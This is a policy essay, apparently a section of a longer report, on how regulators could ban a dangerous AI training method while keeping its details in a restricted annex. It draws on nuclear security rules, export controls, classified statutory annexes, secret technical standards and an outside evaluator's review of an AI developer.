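A class definition for AI training would hide a dangerous configuration among similar harmless ones. Suppose that, without the definition, a skilled team would have to consider 10,000 configurations, only one of which is dangerous. A class of 200 that includes the dangerous one would cut the search to a fiftieth of its original size. A class of 1,000 would cut it only to a tenth, but would also prohibit 999 harmless configurations. The agency could issue permits for those, but each published permit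 would rule out another candidate for anyone looking for the dangerous one. The wider class would also add little protection against a laboratory that can test 1,000 configurations in a week.

The chemical precedent also relies on features that AI training lacks. A chemical has a definite structure, which two laboratories can identify independently, and chemists broadly agree on what makes a family. Developers have no comparable way to classify training configurations, and two rewards that look different can teach a model the same behaviour. The convention also starts from toxicity, which an inspector can look up for a chemical but not for a reward.

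The convention's rule on quantities might transfer better. A government that claims to be testing gas masks needs only a small amount of nerve agent, so a large stock undermines the claim. An editor could study why the brevity reward removes allergy warnings with a small, unreleased model, and training a full-sized one for a million readers would suggest another purpose. A ban could therefore allow research on a class of methods at the scale the research needs, though a small model might not show the same danger as a large one.

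### Naming the technique

On January 6, 2020, the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export software that trains neural networks to analyse geospatial imagery, such as satellite photographs. The requirement applied to exports to every country except Canada. It was an unusually clear case of a government describing a training method in public law.

The rule covered only software "specially designed" for training a deep convolutional neural network, a common design for image recognition. The software also had to have four features, which in order outline the method: letting a user mark objects in the imagery to collect examples, standardising those examples for scale, colour and rotation, training the network on them, and using the trained network to find similar objects in other images.

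That outline can't have done much harm, because the individual steps were standard practice in image recognition. The combination may have revealed which products or military uses worried the government, but a competent engineer would have learned no new technique. The rule was also precise enough that an exporter's lawyer and an engineer could check a product against the four features and determine whether the rule applied. Reuters reported at the time that industry would probably welcome the control, because companies had feared a much broader one.

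The same precision made it easy for newer software to fall outside the rule. The rule covered only software that had all four features, and its text named a single network design, the convolutional network. In October 2020, nine months after the control began, *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, a paper by Google researchers, showed that another design, the transformer, could match or beat the best convolutional networks at image recognition. An engineer who switched to transformers simply because they worked better would have produced software that the rule didn't cover. US export rules also generally exempt already published software, so the control didn't apply to most free public tools.

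The department had placed the software in a temporary category, which lasts one year. It could renew the control twice, for a year each time, provided the United States had asked an international export-control group to adopt it. The department renewed the control in 2021 and 2022, extending it to January 2023, the normal three-year limit. A further extension would have required a senior official to find that it served national security or foreign policy. The description of the software remains in the public record of federal rules, where anyone can read it whether or not exporters still need a licence.

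A drafter who names a technique should therefore expect it to stay public for longer than the rule stays useful. That may be acceptable when teams in the reconstruction test already find the method without the draft, or when many careless developers need a clear warning. It is much harder to justify for a configuration that only one laboratory has found, because the agency would permanently reveal the secret to get a definition that the next change in network design might make obsolete.

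### The draft treaty's broad categories

*Article VIII* of the draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website tries to cover dangerous research without describing any particular method. It applies to research that advances the most capable AI or makes the treaty harder to enforce, and it restricts five categories:

1. improvements to the methods for creating frontier models that would increase their capabilities or make AI more efficient to develop or use;
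2. training methods that spread the work across many locations, or that suit widely available or consumer hardware;
3. research into kinds of AI other than machine learning;
4. advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components;
5. designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The category of improved training methods is defined partly by a result. It covers almost any successful research on frontier models without revealing which improvement would be dangerous. But researchers often can't tell whether an idea will improve a model, and so whether it falls in the category, until they have tried it.

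The categories for consumer hardware and for alternatives to machine learning reveal more, because they identify ways a developer might avoid controls on large data centres. These methods are already well known, so the treaty probably reveals little that is new.

The treaty would create an agency, the ISIA, whose Research Controls division would have to classify all restricted research as Controlled or Banned. Governments would have to monitor Controlled research and make it available to the division for review. They could not conduct Banned research, and would have to prevent everyone in their jurisdiction from doing so. The treaty would also forbid them to help with Banned research, including by teaching or publishing it.

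The phrase "improvements to training methods" is vague enough to publish safely, but researchers can't tell from it which improvements are Banned and which are only Controlled. The division has to decide that, and *Article VIII* requires it to interpret the boundary and answer questions about it from researchers, organisations and governments. It can also change the boundary as conditions change. Every ruling brings back the recipe problem by adding detail that the treaty left out, and moving a single method from Controlled to Banned would be strong evidence that somebody had discovered a danger.

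Even yes-or-no answers can reveal which configuration is banned. Suppose the division has banned one of 1,000 similar configurations, and a researcher may ask whether a group of them contains anything Banned. Each answer can halve the list, so ten questions are enough to find the banned one (2^10 is 1,024). If the researcher may ask about only one configuration at a time, the search takes about 500 questions on average. The division could slow the search by limiting questions, or by banning many similar but harmless configurations along with the dangerous one.

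Broad categories let governments agree on a treaty before anyone has settled which methods are dangerous, and they let the division respond to new discoveries without renegotiating the text. If the division banned a whole category, it would have no fine line to explain, but it would also stop a lot of harmless work, including some that might make AI safer. The Controlled group exists to avoid this.

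The division would also attract spies, because it would receive Controlled research from every member country and know why it had banned the rest. Each country would have a representative there. If 60 countries joined and each representative independently had a 1% chance per year of leaking something important, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45%. Even without a leak, the details could not stay inside the division, because each government would need to know what to prohibit at home, and its prosecutors would eventually need wording that a court would not find too vague.

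*Article VIII* neither requires the division to publish its rulings nor provides for keeping them confidential. A very detailed published ruling might come close to sharing Banned research, which the treaty forbids. If the division didn't publish its rulings, researchers would have only five broad categories and couldn't tell which work within them was prohibited, unless the division showed the details to the people who had to obey them.

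## Splitting the rule into public text and a restricted annex

The closest working model for a restricted annex is the US rule on the kind of attack a nuclear power plant must be able to repel. Citizens' groups denounced the rule as secret rulemaking, and a federal appeals court reviewed it in 2009.

### The design basis threat

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants in the United States, requires each plant's owner to plan guards, barriers and training to defend against an imagined attacker called the design basis threat. The NRC issued the first version in 1977 and added truck bombs in 1994, the year after the first bombing of the World Trade Center.

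After September 11, 2001, the NRC wanted plants to prepare for a stronger attacker. On April 29, 2003, it ordered them to do so and described the new threat in secret attachments, without giving the public notice or a chance to comment. Public Citizen, a consumer group, and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a California group, sued that June. They argued that the NRC had rewritten a public regulation without following the procedure for changing one. Their lawyers' *Brief for Petitioners* (Nelson and Rosenbaum, 2007) reports that the NRC told the court, after all the briefs were filed, that it would start a public rulemaking, and that the court put the case on hold. In 2005 Congress required a rulemaking and listed 12 factors for the NRC to consider, including suicide attacks and threats from water and air.

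The final rule, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), splits the description of the attacker between a public regulation and restricted papers called adversary characteristics documents:

| Feature | Public regulation | Restricted documents |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Well-trained people, willing to kill or be killed, in one group, several groups or alone | How many |
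| Weapons | "Suitable weapons", including hand-held automatic ones | Which weapons and ammunition |
| Vehicles | Land and water vehicles | Specific vehicles |
| Bombs | A bomb in a land or water vehicle | How large |

Some of the restricted material is classified. The rest is Safeguards Information, a US category of unclassified but legally protected details about nuclear security. Two restricted guides explain how to comply.

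*Design Basis Threat* (2005), a proposed rule from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains how the agency decided what to make public. The public needed to know the types of attack to comment on the rule, but details such as the size of the force "could substantially assist an adversary in planning an attack". The NRC settled on about the same level of detail as in the existing regulation, which any attacker could already read. An agency that bans a newly discovered training method has no earlier text as a benchmark, so it would have to test its wording from scratch.

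### The charge of secret rulemaking

The NRC received 919 comments, from about 903 individuals, 13 citizen groups, two industry groups, a utility and a county. About 820 asked for "beamhenges" (shields of steel beams and cables to stop an aircraft) or something similar. Far fewer comments were about secrecy, but they came from both the nuclear industry and its critics.

The critics accused the NRC of "simply codifying secret orders to avoid public scrutiny". They argued that because the proposal left out the specifics, the agency could change the real requirements at any time without telling anyone. The industry groups wanted the NRC to incorporate the restricted documents by reference, which means giving them legal force by naming them in the rule. The agency would then have had to consult the industry before changing them.

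The NRC rejected both complaints. It replied that the public text contained every requirement plants must legally meet, and that this was enough for people to comment on. Many had already commented on the number of attackers and the amount of explosives. The NRC said the restricted documents were guidance and "not legally enforceable", and US law lets agencies issue guidance without public comment. Incorporating the documents into the rule by reference would contradict their status as guidance, and might also expose them to disclosure under the laws on publishing federal rules.

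Other parts of the same notice suggest that the restricted documents matter more than this. The rule covers two threats, sabotage and the theft of nuclear material that could be used in a bomb. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission acknowledged that the legal requirements for both threats are the same, but that the restricted documents give power reactors and fuel plants different instructions for meeting them. Those differences are classified, so anyone who reads only the public text would miss a distinction that matters to the plants.

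Cost is another example. The law forbids the NRC to consider cost when it decides how much protection is adequate, and the agency said it had not done so in the public rule. But it said cost might be a factor in the guidance on how to comply. An agency can thus consider something in a restricted document that it must ignore in the public rule, and outsiders cannot check how much difference it made.

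### Whether unenforceable guidance can carry a ban

The nuclear guidance isn't binding, but it works in practice because plants need the NRC's approval. The agency reviews each owner's security plan and stages mock attacks at every power reactor site at least once every three years. An owner who prepared for a much smaller bomb than the guidance describes would probably fail the review.

A criminal ban has no such review to rely on. Non-binding guidance can help people apply a ban that is already in the public text, but it cannot extend the ban. Suppose a public clause reads "No one may train a recipe model with a reward likely to remove safety information", and restricted guidance lists rewards for brevity and for rhyme as examples. If a developer uses a brevity reward, the prosecutor still has to prove that it was likely to remove safety information. The guidance might help to show what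 the agency's experts believe, but the court must decide for itself. If nobody can prove that a rhyme reward is likely to remove safety information, a developer who uses one has committed no offence, even though the guidance lists it.

An agency could try to enforce the guidance anyway, but US courts can find that a document is a binding rule even if the agency calls it guidance. In 2000, a federal appeals court set aside an Environmental Protection Agency guidance document because the agency was treating it as binding and had never put it through public comment.

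A better solution is to copy the nuclear system of approvals. The public clause could forbid anyone to train a recipe model except under a plan that the agency has approved. The offence would be training without an approved plan or departing from it. A developer would know whether it had done either without seeing the guidance, which the agency would use only to decide which plans to approve. The drawback is that this turns a ban on one method into a licensing system for all developers, including the many who would never have used the method. The agency would also have to refuse some plans, and each refusal would give the developer a hint about the banned method.

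Congress could instead pass a statute that makes the annex binding and exempts it from publication. This would settle the annex's legal status, but a court might still refuse to convict someone who had no access to it. The EU's highest court, for example, has refused to enforce an unpublished annex on aviation security against passengers.

The NRC can tell a plant's owner what attacks to expect without creating a new attacker, because the owner has no use for a plan to attack its own reactor. An AI developer, however, may be able to use the method the annex describes, so showing the annex to every developer would also give it to the reckless ones. The NRC also deals with a limited number of licensed sites, while an AI agency might not know who all the developers are.

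### The price of "one or more teams"

The nuclear rule also shows the risk of loose public wording. The 2005 proposal required plants to defend against a force "capable of operating as one or more teams". Several commenters objected to the word "or", citing a 2005 decision in which a licensing board found this kind of phrase ambiguous. They argued that an owner could read it as a choice and prepare for one team or for two while ignoring the possibility of three.

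The NRC rewrote the phrase without conceding that it was ambiguous. The final rule requires a plant to defend against a force that can operate "in each of the following modes": a single group at one entry point, several groups at several entry points, a mixture of groups and individuals, and individuals at separate entry points. The agency explained that a plan would not comply if it could defeat only a single group or only several smaller groups.

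Without that change, the restricted documents might not have closed the gap. Even if they had specified three teams, an owner who prepared for one could have argued that the binding text allowed it and that the guidance was unenforceable.

The same thing could happen with recipes if a public clause required developers to show, before training, that a reward preserves allergy warnings in "one or more kinds of recipe". The restricted guidance might list soups, sauces and cakes because the agency knows the trouble appears mainly in cakes. A developer could then test only soups and claim to have complied. Changing the public text to "every kind of recipe the model will handle" would close the gap without mentioning cakes.

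Drafters can therefore be strict about words such as "each", "all" and "or", because these words define how much a developer must do and usually reveal nothing about the dangerous method. The technical nouns need protection. The new nuclear text was clearer about the plants' duty but still didn't disclose the number of attackers.

### What the appeal court decided

Public Citizen, Mothers for Peace and the State of New York challenged the 2007 rule in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. They objected mainly that the rule did not require plants to defend against air attacks. The court rejected the challenge in July 2009. One of the three judges dissented on air attacks but agreed with the others about the secret information.

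Writing for the majority in *Public Citizen v. NRC*, Hall (2009) took a single paragraph to hold that the NRC had not acted improperly by relying on non-public information when it made the rule. The Atomic Energy Act specifically allows the agency to withhold Safeguards Information, and the general law on rulemaking exempts information that another statute protects. The NRC could also draw on its own files and expertise. Hall added that nobody could require it to reveal classified information about nuclear facilities.

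The challengers' lawyers, Nelson and Rosenbaum, wanted the NRC to add a record of certain communications to the public file and let people comment on it. They had not asked the court to publish the restricted documents. In January 2003, the agency had circulated draft views on the attacker's attributes and asked where a plant's responsibility ended and the government's began, but none of the replies were in the file. The lawyers argued that sensitive content did not excuse the lack of any record.

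The court did not decide:

- whether the restricted documents are binding in practice, as the critics claimed;
- whether the NRC could punish an owner for departing from them;
- whether the public text alone gives fair notice, meaning that people can learn what the law forbids before they are punished;
- whether the secret orders of 2003 were lawful, which was the subject of the earlier case in another court.

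The decision therefore supports letting an agency use secret evidence to write a public rule, but not convicting anyone under a secret rule. Even this use of secret evidence depends on a nuclear security statute, so an AI agency would need Congress to create a similar protected category for training methods.

### Secret lists in export control

Governments have generally published the export control lists that exporters must obey, even though rivals can learn what a country considers valuable from what it refuses to sell. They have generally kept the discussions and analysis behind those lists confidential.

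| Regime | Public | Confidential or classified |
|---|---|---|
| CoCom, the Cold War committee that coordinated Western embargoes until 1994 | Members' national control lists | The committee's own lists and discussions |
| US Militarily Critical Technologies List, which Congress ordered in 1979 | An unclassified version, from the mid-1980s | The full early list |
| Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor for arms and dual-use goods | Control lists | Members' exchanges about sales and refusals |
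| Nuclear Suppliers Group, Missile Technology Control Regime and Australia Group | Control lists | Members' exchanges, including on refused licences |
| US Munitions List | The list, with an entry for classified articles that appear nowhere else on it | What those articles are |

CoCom could keep its lists confidential because it had no direct power over companies. Each member wrote the agreed controls into its own law, which exporters then followed. The secrecy can't have hidden much, since anyone could compare the members' published lists.

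The Militarily Critical Technologies List came closer to a restricted annex. The Defense Department compiled it to identify the know-how that would most help an adversary, and officials used it when they reviewed licences and proposed new controls. Exporters, though, had to follow the Commerce Department's published control list. The classified list influenced what the government banned but didn't define the offence. The NRC claims roughly the same role for its guidance.

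The US Munitions List's entry for classified articles is a public rule that covers secret items without describing them. This is fair to exporters because a company that lawfully holds a classified article has normally been told that it is classified. A training ban could similarly cover "any configuration that the agency has notified to the developer", but it would bind only developers whom the agency had already contacted. Someone who found the method independently would be free to use it.

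None of these regimes requires a private exporter to obey a general control list that it cannot read, so they are a poor precedent for a secret list of crimes, though a good one for keeping the analysis behind a public rule secret.

### Classified annexes to US statutes

Congress has gone further. The law professor Dakota Rudesill found that, over 36 years, it passed 68 statutes with 124 provisions that can reasonably be read as giving legal force to 94 classified documents. Rudesill defines secret law as legal authorities that require compliance but are "classified or otherwise withheld from the public", the Federation of American Scientists reports. Most of the 124 provisions appear to concern the funding, staff and programmes of the intelligence agencies, according to Just Security.

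These classified documents are usually attached to committee reports, not included in the statutes. The Constitution requires a US law to pass both houses of Congress and go to the President for signature. Rudesill explains in Lawfare that the documents don't meet this requirement on their own, so Congress adds a sentence to the public statute that gives them legal force. Members of Congress may read them in a secure room, but few do.

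Officials disagree about how many of the documents are law. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, says the annexes to intelligence bills are not. A congressional staff member agreed that most of them, unlike the classified schedules that authorise spending, lack legal force because the statutes do not incorporate them in the same way. But the staff member told the Federation of American Scientists (2015) that Congress considers the annexes "binding in practical terms" and that the executive branch follows them.

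Intelligence agencies could plausibly follow a restricted annex that no court would enforce, because they have cleared staff who can read it and they depend on Congress for next year's budget. A private developer has no cleared staff, so it might never see the annex and could not follow it. Even if it did see the annex, it might ignore anything a court would not enforce, because it does not depend on Congress for its budget.

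In 1998 another federal appeal court called the idea of secret laws "repugnant" because people can't comply with laws whose existence is concealed. The Federation of American Scientists, which quotes the remark, adds that people can't challenge such laws or seek to amend them. The court's objection would apply only in part to a training ban with a published clause, since everyone would know that the ban and its annex existed. The Federation's objection would still apply, because a citizen who thought the annex too weak or too broad would have nothing specific to criticise.

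Rudesill proposes limiting secret law rather than abolishing it (Scholars Strategy Network, 2016). Secret law should not create crimes or expand their definitions. The government should announce each new piece of secret law, and Congress should see all of it. Each piece should expire or become public after a fairly short time, such as four years.

The limit on crimes would rule out an annex that adds prohibited methods to a criminal statute. It would probably permit an annex that guides the agency in approving training plans, as long as the public text defines the crime as training without approval. Four years would be a long time for an AI annex, though, because rival laboratories might find a method within months.

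### How much time an annex saves

Apart from secrecy, the main practical argument for an annex is that the agency can change it quickly. To change a public rule, a US agency normally has to submit the proposal to a White House office for review, take public comments, and then submit the final version to the same office. By Mark and Scher's figures, each review can take up to 90 days and the comment period lasts 30 to 60 days. With a 60-day comment period, the process can take 240 days, not counting time to draft the rule or answer comments. Complex rules may need 180 days for comments, which would bring the total to 360.

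If the agency also wants new information from developers, it may need separate approval for its forms. Mark and Scher estimate that this could take up to 208 days, although the stages they list add up to 268 days, including the final 60-day review. Some of this work could overlap with the rulemaking, but changing the safety requirements might require new forms and another round of approval.

Real rules can take longer. The NRC published its proposed design basis threat rule on November 7, 2005, and the final version 497 days later, on March 19, 2007. As an independent commission, it did not have to go through the two White House reviews at the time. When the final rule was published, plants had been following the secret orders for nearly four years.

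A delay of 240 days is long for AI. By Epoch AI's estimate, developers could halve the computation they need in that time, so a proposed computing threshold would be out of date before it became final. The agency could change an annex as soon as it had evaluated the evidence. If the evaluation took 30 days, the agency would save at least 210 days.

Agencies can sometimes skip public comment without keeping a rule secret. The law allows this for rules on military or foreign affairs, and when an agency has "good cause", such as an emergency. Congress can also grant exemptions, which Mark and Scher think an AI regulator would need. They cite a 2012 government survey that found about a third of federal rules had been issued without advance notice. However, courts interpret good cause narrowly, and one judge blocked a federal mask mandate during the COVID-19 pandemic partly because the agency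 had invoked it improperly. An emergency rule would also be public. An agency that needs speed but not secrecy should ask for an exemption, and keep the annex for details that would help someone use a banned method.

### Keeping the annex inside the rule

An annex that is easy to change can also grow to cover more than the public agreed to. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can revise its restricted documents without changing the regulation, "provided the changes remain within the scope of the rule text". Looser rule text therefore allows more changes, and the 2007 revision loosened the text in several places. The old rule described weapons "up to and including" hand-held automatic ones, but the new rule has only "including". The NRC also deleted a reference to "an individual" from the passage on inside help. It said it made both changes because it wanted more flexibility.

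The owner of a nuclear plant may therefore have to prepare for a stronger attacker than the public text suggests. In a criminal ban, the same drafting would let an agency create new offences in private. The public text can limit the annex more firmly, but it then reveals more about the banned method. A clause against "harmful rewards, including those based on the length of a recipe" would put almost no limit on the annex. A clause against "rewards based on the length of a recipe" would confine the annex to rewards for length, but it would also tell readers which rewards are dangerous.

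An annex can also become too weak, and outsiders would find that even harder to detect. Plant owners could see the restricted drafts through their trade association, but most citizen groups could not. In 2006, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that NRC staff had changed some of their recommendations after the industry objected. Officials attributed the changes to further analysis of intelligence. The auditors still thought the process made the threat appear to be based on what the industry considered feasible to defend against. AI developers with access to an annex would have a similar opportunity to argue for a narrower one with no opponents present.

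An AI agency could reduce both risks by giving an independent reviewer full access to the annex and the power to strike out anything that goes beyond the public text. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission agreed that changes to its restricted documents would need a documented evaluation, which such a reviewer could examine. Each annex entry could also expire after a year unless the agency renewed it.

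Announcing every change, as Rudesill recommends, is riskier for AI than for intelligence budgets. If an agency announced a new entry a week after a laboratory abruptly cancelled a training run, competitors could guess which run had prompted the entry. The agency could instead publish the number of changes every six months, which would show the public how fast the annex was growing without linking any entry to a particular event.

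## Restricted technical standards and who may read them

A developer can obey a restricted annex only if someone on its staff is allowed to read it, or if an outsider who has read it checks the developer's plans. Firms in other industries have for decades followed technical standards that only approved readers may see.

### Airport explosives detectors

Since 1990, US law has required the government to certify that a baggage scanner can find the explosives likely to bring down an airliner before making airlines use it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wrote the first certification standard in 1993 and added detonators in 1998. The FAA's *Explosives Detection Systems* (1998) contains the unclassified text and, wherever the agency cut something, a note describing the kind of material removed.

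The public part of the FAA's standard for baggage scanners required them to work without relying on an operator's judgment, find explosives whatever their shape or position, and process at least 450 bags an hour. The FAA withheld two tables. One listed the types and quantities of explosive that a scanner had to find, the minimum detection rate and the maximum false-alarm rate. The other listed detonators by make and model. A bomber with the first table would know roughly how small a charge a certified scanner might miss.

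Under the 1998 rules, a manufacturer had to go through these steps:

1. Write to the FAA's security office for the full text, with proof of clearance and an explanation of why it needed to know.
2. Build the scanner, test it and send the FAA the results. The agency could visit the factory and watch the tests.
3. With the FAA's permission, ship the scanner to a government laboratory in Atlantic City for the certification test, and pay all the direct costs, from insurance to laboratory time.
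4. If the scanner passed, wait for a separate decision on whether airlines had to use it. The FAA would first consider its price, size and reliability.

The FAA invited public comment on its plan for testing bulk explosives detectors, which followed a protocol from the National Academy of Sciences, but kept the passing thresholds secret. Outsiders could therefore judge the method without knowing the thresholds. A training ban could also publish its test method and keep its thresholds secret, but only once experts agree on how to test a training configuration for danger.

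The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has since taken over the standards, and TSA's *Explosives Trace Detection Systems; certification criteria* divides the requirements for devices that detect explosive residue in the same way. The Transportation Security Laboratory runs the tests, helps manufacturers understand detection problems, and supplies real explosives for manufacturers to use in developing their software. For trace detectors, certification is the first of three phases before TSA adds a product to its approved list, according to Defense Daily's *TSA Certifies Smiths Detection's IONSCAN 600 ETD*. Petracci's *Explosives Detection System (EDS) Certification and Independent Test and Evaluation* distinguishes certification from operational testing, in which ordinary users try the equipment in realistic conditions.

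A firm that meets a restricted standard can advertise the result without revealing what the standard requires. In August 2026, Smiths Detection announced that its checkpoint software had reached "Level 2AB". *Smiths Detection CT software achieves TSA Level 2AB certification* (Pack, 2026) reported that this was TSA's most rigorous explosives standard for checkpoints. The announcement gives buyers the grade without revealing much to a bomber about the quantities behind it.

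An unsuccessful manufacturer could usually see where it fell short by comparing its own results with the tables, but only if it had clearance to read them. In 1998, the FAA could also test a device that met only some of the requirements and vouch for its performance without certifying it, which might help the manufacturer find a partner with the missing technology.

The approved readers also helped write the standard. The FAA received one comment on its public text, from a pilots' union, and five on the restricted parts. The restricted comments led it to add a detonator to the list, and it filed its replies where only approved readers could see them. Nuclear regulators have also allowed only cleared readers to comment on a restricted guide, according to the NRC's *Guidance for the Application of Radiological Sabotage Design-Basis Threat* (2022).

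### The TEMPEST standards

Electronic equipment gives off faint signals that can reveal the data inside it. Engineers at Bell Laboratories noticed this during the Second World War, when a cipher machine produced spikes on an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory. TEMPEST is the US government's name for its work on preventing such leaks.

The National Security Agency (NSA) leads the writing of the US standards, and NATO has a parallel set with three levels. Level A is for places where an eavesdropper could be in the next room, about a metre away. Levels B and C assume distances of roughly 20 and 100 metres. The levels are public, but the limits on emissions are classified. Only government staff and cleared employees of manufacturers and test laboratories can read them.

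A laboratory tests a computer by putting it in a shielded room, running known data through it and searching for signals that match the data. A government authority reviews the report and decides whether to certify the product. If the computer fails, the engineers need to know which signal was too strong, but a spy could use the same information to know where to listen. A useful failure report therefore needs as much protection as the standard. An AI agency would have the same difficulty explaining why it refused a training plan.

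The limits stayed secret long after the problem became public. In 1985, the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck published a demonstration that inexpensive equipment could read a computer screen from a distance. Twenty years later, civilian manufacturers still had no official limits to follow, so Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, proposed some in *Security Limits for Compromising Emanations* (2005).

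Secrecy also made waste harder to spot. In 1994, a commission that reported to the US defence secretary and the director of central intelligence described an internal review of domestic TEMPEST rules. The review suggested that the government had spent hundreds of millions of dollars guarding against a weakness that spies were very unlikely to exploit. Only insiders could discover this, because outsiders could not compare the requirements with the threat. Outsiders could likewise fail to notice that a restricted AI annex still banned a method long after anyone had a reason to use it.

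### The aviation security manual

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, publishes security standards for governments in Annex 17 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. The separate Aviation Security Manual (Doc 8973) explains how to meet them. ICAO writes the manual with experts from member states and restricts it to national authorities and the organisations they approve, such as airports and airlines.

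Most people who carry out the rules don't need the manual. Annex 17 requires each government to write a national security programme and give airports and airlines the parts that concern them. An airport then uses its part to write instructions for staff, so a baggage screener learns how to handle a suspicious bag without learning how the whole system works.

ICAO audits governments against the public standards in Annex 17 and does not certify products against the manual. A government that falls short receives a confidential report and submits a plan to correct the problems. ICAO tells other governments about the most serious concerns, but passengers do not see the detailed findings.

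This system works without a binding manual because the public text sets out the duties. It also relies on governments to decide who gets access. A treaty body for AI could do the same, though a government that wanted to give its own laboratories an advantage might show them more than they needed to see.

### Choosing how people get access

An agency can combine several ways of controlling access to an annex:

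| Arrangement | What people see | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance of named staff | Approved employees read the annex | Months of waiting | Readers take the knowledge to their next job |
| Secure reading room | Approved visitors read it on guarded premises | Building, guards and travel | Visitors can memorise a short rule |
| Summary for engineers | Engineers get a broader instruction | Loss of harmless work | The summary may reveal the method or miss a case |
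| Need to know | Each reader sees only the relevant entry | Staff to match entries to readers | The agency must know the developer's plans |

Clearance is slow. In late 2024, the fastest 90% of cases at the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which handles most US background investigations, took an average of about eight months for Top Secret and about four and a half months for Secret. The government charged roughly $5,000 to $6,000 for a Top Secret investigation and several hundred dollars for a Secret one, so the delay matters more than the fee. In the earlier example of four laboratories searching for a dangerous method, one found it after an average of three to six months, so a new reader might not be cleared until after the secret had stopped being useful.

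Congress could avoid some of this delay with a category like Safeguards Information, which requires a background check and a need to know but not a full security clearance. However, the vetting would be less thorough.

*Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone* proposes secure reading rooms for a somewhat different purpose, which is to let auditors examine a model's weights without the risk of a leak. SCIFs are the secure rooms that intelligence agencies use, where visitors give up their phones and inspectors search for hidden devices. A reading room protects a long technical file better than a one-line ban, because visitors can't memorise billions of weights but can easily remember "do not reward brevity".

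A summary can hide that line from most of the staff. If the annex bans rewards for brevity, a cleared reviewer at the cooking website could tell the engineers not to reward any feature of a recipe's form. The engineers would lose harmless options, such as a reward for tidy layout, but would not learn which reward was dangerous. The agency should run the reconstruction test on the summary as well as the annex.

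A need-to-know rule works best when the agency sees a training plan first and then shows the reviewer only the entry that applies to it. If an automated check returns only a result, the agency doesn't have to show even that entry. METR, whose staff handle confidential material from AI developers, limits who knows what, partly to reduce the risk from insiders.

### Who pays and who falls behind

Much of the cost of reading an annex is fixed, so it falls hardest on small firms. If two cleared reviewers, a secure room and legal advice cost $600,000 a year, a company with sales of $10 billion would spend 0.006% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with sales of $3 million would spend 20%. If the agency provided the room and paid for the clearances, and the start-up's cost fell to $60,000, the start-up would still spend 2% of its revenue.

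The FAA concluded in 1998 that its standard would cost small firms little, mainly the expense of obtaining the restricted text. But it said it could not determine how many small firms were in the market or might want to enter it, and manufacturers also had to pay for certification. InVision's scanner was the first to be certified, in 1994, according to Hallowell (2008). InVision had no certified competitor until L-3 won certification in 1998, though secrecy may have had little to do with that gap, since the technology was difficult.

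Companies that can read a rule have other advantages. They can press the agency to change it, and they can design close to its limits, while competitors without access have to leave a wide margin. An AI annex might also contain trade secrets. If the agency bans a configuration because one laboratory tried it, every other laboratory with access learns something about that laboratory's research.

Requiring security clearances would also exclude many individual researchers. US clearances generally require citizenship, with narrow exceptions, and AI laboratories recruit worldwide. MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, based on 2022 data, found that 38% of leading AI researchers at US institutions had taken their first degree in China, compared with 37% in the United States. Some of those educated in China have since become US citizens, but a clearance rule could still prevent many laboratories'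 best reviewers from reading the standards.

Universities depend on publication and on students from abroad, so many avoid classified work on campus. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology does such work at a separate laboratory. An academic who wanted to study why a banned method was dangerous might have to join a company or a government laboratory.

Open-weight developers, who publish their models for anyone to download, would find the annex hardest to use. Thousands of strangers may train a published model further, and no agency could clear them all to read the annex. If the ban applied to these people too, they would need a public rule they could follow without clearance.

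An agency could publish a list of permitted configurations, so that anyone who stayed within it would comply with the ban. But a nearly complete list would make the dangerous configurations easier to find. In the earlier example, where one of 10,000 configurations is dangerous, a list of 9,800 permitted configurations would leave only 200 to search. A list of 5,000 would only halve the search, and might still cover most ordinary work if the agency chose the entries well.

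### What METR could report about Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 shows what an outside reviewer can tell the public about restricted technical material. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29 and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

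*An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Outside evaluators get what Anthropic calls "employee-like access" to this information and publish their conclusions.

METR corrected a misleading public impression even though it had to leave out key intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic had said in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in a private version and called a factor above 2 "plausible". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review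 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A reviewer of a restricted annex could likewise report, without describing a banned method, that the public summary understated the annex or that the agency had gone beyond the public clause.

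The arrangement also depended on Anthropic's goodwill. The company could decline individual requests, and midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. A legal right of access would protect a reviewer from being shut out, but the few people with the expertise would probably still move between reviewers and developers.

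Reviewers also become targets. *Update on Security at METR* (2026) discloses that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and tried to reach the organisation's internal data in May. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses.

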